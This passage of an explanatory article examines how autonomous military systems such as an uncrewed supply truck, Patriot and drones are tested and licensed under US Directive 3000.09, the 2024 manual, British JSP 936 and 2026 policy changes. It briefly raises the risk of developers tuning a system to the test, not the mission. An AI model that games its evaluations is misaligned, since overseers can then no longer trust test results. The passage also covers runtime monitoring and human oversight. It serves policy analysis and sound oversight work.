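φ / (φ + (1 − φ)(1 − *r*)^*m*).

With φ at 80 per cent and *r* at 5 per cent, they need 31 clean missions to reach 95 per cent. If the new fault appears on only 1 per cent of missions, they need about 155. The formula excludes missions from before the update because they could not have revealed the new fault. Engineers can save more time by raising φ, for example by showing that the update touched only an isolated display.

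*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds a more extreme case with self-driving cars. An old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and assessors are 80 per cent confident that the new version is safer. To claim conservatively, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version is 100 times safer than human drivers, they still need another 69 million miles, because their 20 per cent doubt is far more than the 5 per cent allowed.

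Failures in service should change the assurance case too. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) starts with the probabilities in the case before deployment and updates them with counts from operation. Suppose testing the truck's monitor gave evidence equivalent to 99 successes and one failure, and in service the monitor works 48 times out of 50. The combined evidence is equivalent to 147 successes in 150, so the expected failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. If the detector still misses as many people as before, the expected number of collisions also doubles, and the authority may have to narrow the licence.

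Software that changes itself in service would make this bookkeeping nearly impossible, since every truck could soon have its own version. Porter and colleagues advise the Pentagon not to pursue such systems for now. They prefer to collect new experiences, retrain periodically and test each update before the whole fleet receives it. Tate and colleagues would allow learning systems but recertify them periodically. If what a system learned made it necessary to narrow its licence, its users might be able to restore the original version.

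### Bias and the demands of war

Assurance cases can encourage confirmation bias. Engineers start with the conclusion that the truck is safe and then gather support for it, and they usually work for an organisation that wants to field it. Selective reporting alone can make the truck look much safer than it is. If the truck fails on 1 per cent of missions, a set of 100 missions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no failures. A team that runs five sets and puts only the best in its case has a 90 per cent chance of reporting no failures.

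Listing defeaters helps only if someone has a reason to find serious ones. The authority could pay a separate team to look for flaws in the case, and require engineers to register every test before they run it and report every result. Porter and colleagues also want to keep evaluators' exact measures from developers, who could otherwise tune a system to the test instead of the mission. These steps make bias harder to act on, but people must still judge whether a doubt, such as one about kneeling soldiers, is serious enough to hold up a licence.

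A different objection is that an army at war may need a system to do its riskiest task first. Ten trucks that each make one trip a day need a month to complete 300 missions, and evidence from quiet roads may be little help in predicting how they will perform under fire. Patriot crews needed automatic engagement against ballistic missiles and could hardly have spent a year practising on something safer while under attack.

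But stages do not have to run strictly from low risk to high. Tate and colleagues allow a wider range of missions within a narrower set of conditions. An army could have licensed Patriot's automatic mode for ballistic missiles during heavy attacks, but required positive identification before a battery fired at anything classified as an anti-radiation missile. A commander may also accept a known risk to avoid a greater one. If the enemy kills a driver on one crewed trip in 50, an uncrewed truck that hits a bystander on one trip in 200 might be the better choice. The assurance case gives the commander some basis for the second figure, but it cannot make that figure reliable on a road unlike any the truck has driven. The authority should record such a mission as an exception rather than a promotion.

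### How far the idea has spread

The Pentagon's guidebook now recommends task-based certification, which closely resembles staged licensing. Testers certify a system for specific tasks, as they would a trainee, and withhold certification for any task where the evidence is too weak. The department says the method is gaining prominence, but its description names no programme that uses it. The department also deliberately left out of the guidebook who should be responsible for what. It acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time and money to build, and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective.

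Parts of the proposal already exist elsewhere. Porter and colleagues consider Tesla's "shadow testing" partly similar to their shadow decisions. The X-62A team also built up to nose-to-nose passes in stages, but as part of a test programme rather than under a licence for service. A licensing authority would have had to decide what the agents could do without safety pilots, and the published record contains little evidence for that decision.

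## The US rules on testing autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department revised it in January 2023, added a manual for operational testers in December 2024 and published a guidebook for developmental testers in September 2025. The directive and the manual are binding, but the guidebook is advisory. Neither binding document sets a maximum failure rate for a weapon.

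### Which systems the directive covers

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon counts as autonomous even if its operator can override it, so Patriot in automatic mode qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

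The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or mines. It therefore does not cover the supply truck, although the truck could hit and kill someone. The directive would apply if the army fitted the truck with a gun that selected its own targets.

The 2023 revision changed the procedure more than it changed the limits. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles and a flowchart for officials, but still did not forbid autonomous weapons.

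### What testers have to show

Every armed system under the directive must go through rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt, and that it completes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or get further input from its operator.

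Officials decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive asks them to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. If they accepted one unintended engagement in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent engagements, none of them unintended, to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty live firings with no unintended engagements would leave an upper bound of 14 per cent on the rate, so most of the evidence has to come from sources other than live firing.

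| Requirement | Evidence that could meet it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon works against an adaptive enemy | Trials against an opposing team that changes its tactics after each run | Tactics and equipment the team does not have |
| It stays within the intended time and area | Proof of a monitor that blocks firing outside them, then trials with false positions | Navigation errors that also mislead the monitor |
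| Trained operators understand its status and controls | Unannounced faults, with operators asked what the weapon will do next | Attention after months of routine |
| A change has not weakened critical safety features | Old scenarios rerun in simulation, repeated proofs and some live trials | Conditions that the simulator represents badly |
| Developers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly | A timed exercise in which they change and retest the software | New faults that the correction introduces |

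An opposing team produces a different kind of evidence from repeated trials. The team learns from each run, so the runs are not independent and the 3/*n* rule does not apply. But the amount of effort the team spent helps show how likely it was to miss a weakness. If it had a one in ten chance of finding a particular weakness on each day of trying, the chance of missing it for 30 days would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. An enemy with a better jammer might have a higher chance each day, and could find the weakness in an afternoon.

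The rules on retesting suit conventional software better than learned software. After the first operational test, testers must look for new "operating states" and for changes in how the system moves between states. If the truck's designers add a sixth control mode, the number of possible switches from one mode to another rises from 20 to 30. The operational test office can then order tests of the new mode and may require another test of the whole system. But retraining a detector can change what the truck does within every mode without adding a mode or a transition. The directive still requires testing after such a change, but checking for new states would not show testers what to test.

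### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the weapon's design and test plans. Before fielding, the vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary examine the test results, training and controls, and check that someone will monitor the weapon in service. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

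Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting only equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably fall into the second group, although the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 had people aboard. The exemption makes sense against ballistic missiles, but it relies on an operator's supervision, which did not prevent either shootdown. An exempt weapon still has to pass its tests, but the three officials do not have to agree that the results are good enough.

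The Pentagon has disclosed little about how often it uses the review. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Developers may have had no weapons ready for review, or may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Either way, outsiders had no record from which to judge how strict the review was.

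The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirement to test still applies. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including its reason and expected duration, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

### What the manual adds

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also covers unarmed systems, so the truck would have to meet its requirements. Its most useful addition is a set of test data that developers never see. This set shares no examples with the data used to train or tune the software, and it includes unfamiliar and misleading inputs. For the truck's detector, testers might withhold video of kneeling soldiers filmed in a season missing from the training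 data.

This protection weakens each time testers explain a failure, because developers learn something about the hidden examples. The manual partly deals with this by having testers add new hidden examples over time.

Testers also have to define what makes a test adequate. They might measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or whether the test includes the combinations of conditions found in operations. As a practical substitute for full coverage, testers could require the truck's test to include 95 per cent of its 3,040 pairs of conditions, or 2,888, though the manual does not set a percentage.

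For the handoff, testers have to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour in time to act. Trials in which everything works cannot provide this evidence. In such a test of Watchkeeper, testers would have given crews false altimeter readings and asked them whether the computer had registered a landing.

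Programmes also need a plan for the years after fielding, with criteria that trigger new tests. Testers have to support monitoring that detects when incoming data have drifted from the data used before, as well as ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the department considers its test procedures for them immature. The manual therefore excludes the X-62A's dogfighting agents and the language-model agents that plan casualty evacuations. If such an agent controlled a weapon, the directive would still require rigorous testing, but the manual would not cover how to do it.

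### Advice in the guidebook and the British approach

The September 2025 guidebook recommends methods such as assurance cases, task-based certification and runtime monitors. Programme managers can ignore all of them if they meet the programme's binding requirements in some other way. The guidebook may still have influence, because officials who have to declare "sufficient confidence" need a reason to do so. An assurance case that answers the serious doubts would give them that reason, and they could refuse approval to a programme without one.

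The UK Ministry of Defence takes a broader approach in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part it published in November 2024. JSP 936 covers all AI in British defence, from office software to weapons, throughout its life, whereas the American senior review applies only to certain weapons. It also requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers who are accountable for responsible use of AI. British equipment programmes have long used safety cases, so engineers already know the form of argument that the American guidebook only recommends. Under either approach, it is still difficult to decide how much evidence is enough.

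### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, ordered the operational test office cut from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The office approves test plans for major weapons, sets standards and decides when some changes need retesting. With half the staff, it has less capacity to notice when a software update needs retesting.

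Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Some of its former work may move to the armed services, which have their own operational testers. Those testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons, so they may find it harder to report poor results.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine predicts a move from systems where people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. It suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible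 for complying with the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The doctrine does not change the test rules, but if people only monitor attacks, testers will have to measure whether those people notice a rare mistake after hours of correct decisions.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

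The same memorandum orders standard methods for testing and validating AI within 120 days, though officials may keep some of them secret, and plans for a national-security AI test range if Congress provides the money. It also defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Read literally, this definition requires evidence from outside the intended conditions, when testers already cannot cover the conditions inside them. Testers could still check that a system detects when it has left its intended conditions and then stops or asks for help.

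The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a replacement is published, the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would make the existing review a legal requirement and specify criteria for verification and testing. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful because they are more common than accidents and do less harm. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive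 but give it more discretion. Negotiators were still working on the final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* was published.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. He created Project Agincourt to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders want the command to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the leaders expect Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has.

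Project Agincourt is meant to try out a way of buying weapons that brings together operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That probably means giving more weight to competitions, exercises and combat performance when deciding what to buy in large numbers. The army has already ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal year 2028.

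Competitions can compare systems under the same conditions, but the winner's score tends to overstate its true success rate. If ten drones each have a true success rate of 70 per cent and make 20 attacks, luck alone will raise the top score to about 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, on average. Testers can correct for this by retesting the winner in new trials before the Pentagon buys thousands.

The new structure also affects who judges the results. The National Law Review predicts that a joint task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. The Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside operators can learn about a new enemy tactic within days. But a command that has promised to field weapons by a certain date has a reason to accept weak evidence, so an independent office would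 still need enough staff to check its work.

### What delay costs

The argument for faster approval is that soldiers die while useful weapons await it. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Hegseth as saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The report also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure supports buying drones, but it is weak evidence that autonomous drones are reliable because it includes drones that people fly by remote control.

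A simple example shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose a defensive weapon would save two soldiers a month, but has a one in ten chance of containing a fault that would kill 40 friendly troops before anyone corrected it. Fielding it untested would kill 4 friendly troops on average. Delaying it for six months of testing would lose 12 lives, so the delay would not be worthwhile even if the tests were certain to find the fault. A two-week delay would lose one life, and tests with a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault would save 2.4 lives on average. The best policy here is a short test aimed at the worst fault, followed by more testing while the weapon is in use. If the chance of a fault were one in two, six months of testing that was certain to find it would save 20 lives on average and lose 12. Officials therefore need some early testing to help them decide how long to delay the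 weapon.

Critics of the revision worry that the Pentagon will set the deadline first and fit the tests into whatever time remains. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that hasty fielding could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might cause such an incident to persuade an allied country to close its bases to American forces. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the technology was not yet reliable enough.

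Supporters and critics of faster fielding can agree that parts of the policy are out of date. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Under the current definitions, if one program recommends a target, another assigns a drone and an officer approves the attack in five seconds, the drone may count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review. Testing the whole chain could show whether the officer ever catches a mistake.

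### Combat as a source of evidence

Combat creates the conditions that testers find hardest to reproduce: an enemy who wants to win, damaged equipment, tired operators and improvised tactics. It can expose a bad assumption within days. A weapon that has worked for months against a capable enemy has passed a test that no range can offer, and ignoring that record would be foolish.

The record is hard to interpret, however, because nobody controls the conditions. If a drone misses, the cause may be wind, jamming, a poor map or its own software, and the unit cannot repeat the attack with one condition changed. Even an apparent success may be a mistake, because video can confirm that the drone destroyed a truck without showing who was in it.

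Records are also incomplete. Suppose an autonomous drone makes 100 attacks and sends back usable video from 60, of which 57 show the intended target destroyed. The success rate in the recorded attacks is 95 per cent, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 57 to 97 per cent, because the other 40 could all have failed or all have succeeded. The attacks without usable video are unlikely to be typical, because jamming that cuts the video link may also disrupt the drone.

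Commanders also choose where to use a weapon. Suppose a weapon succeeds in 98 per cent of attacks in open country and 70 per cent in towns. If commanders use it in open country nine times out of ten, its recorded success rate will be about 95 per cent. If the army then buys thousands and uses half of them in towns, the rate will fall to 84 per cent, even if the new weapons have no manufacturing faults. By then, the enemy will also have had time to study the weapon.

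According to Hawley, the US Army became overconfident in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War and began to rely on its automatic mode. But Patriot's success against ballistic missiles was weak evidence that it could avoid hitting friendly aircraft in a crowded sky. The 2003 war provided better evidence, when Patriot shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. Operational tests had already revealed the misclassified tracks, so combat mainly showed how serious that fault was.

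Armed forces can make combat evidence more useful by recording every use of a weapon, including aborted attacks. They can limit the harm by first using a new weapon in a narrow area, against targets that are hard to mistake for civilians or friendly troops. The 2023 directive would still require them to do the earlier work. It defines fielding as placing a weapon into operational use, even as a prototype, so a weapon that needs senior review must get it before its first combat trial unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.
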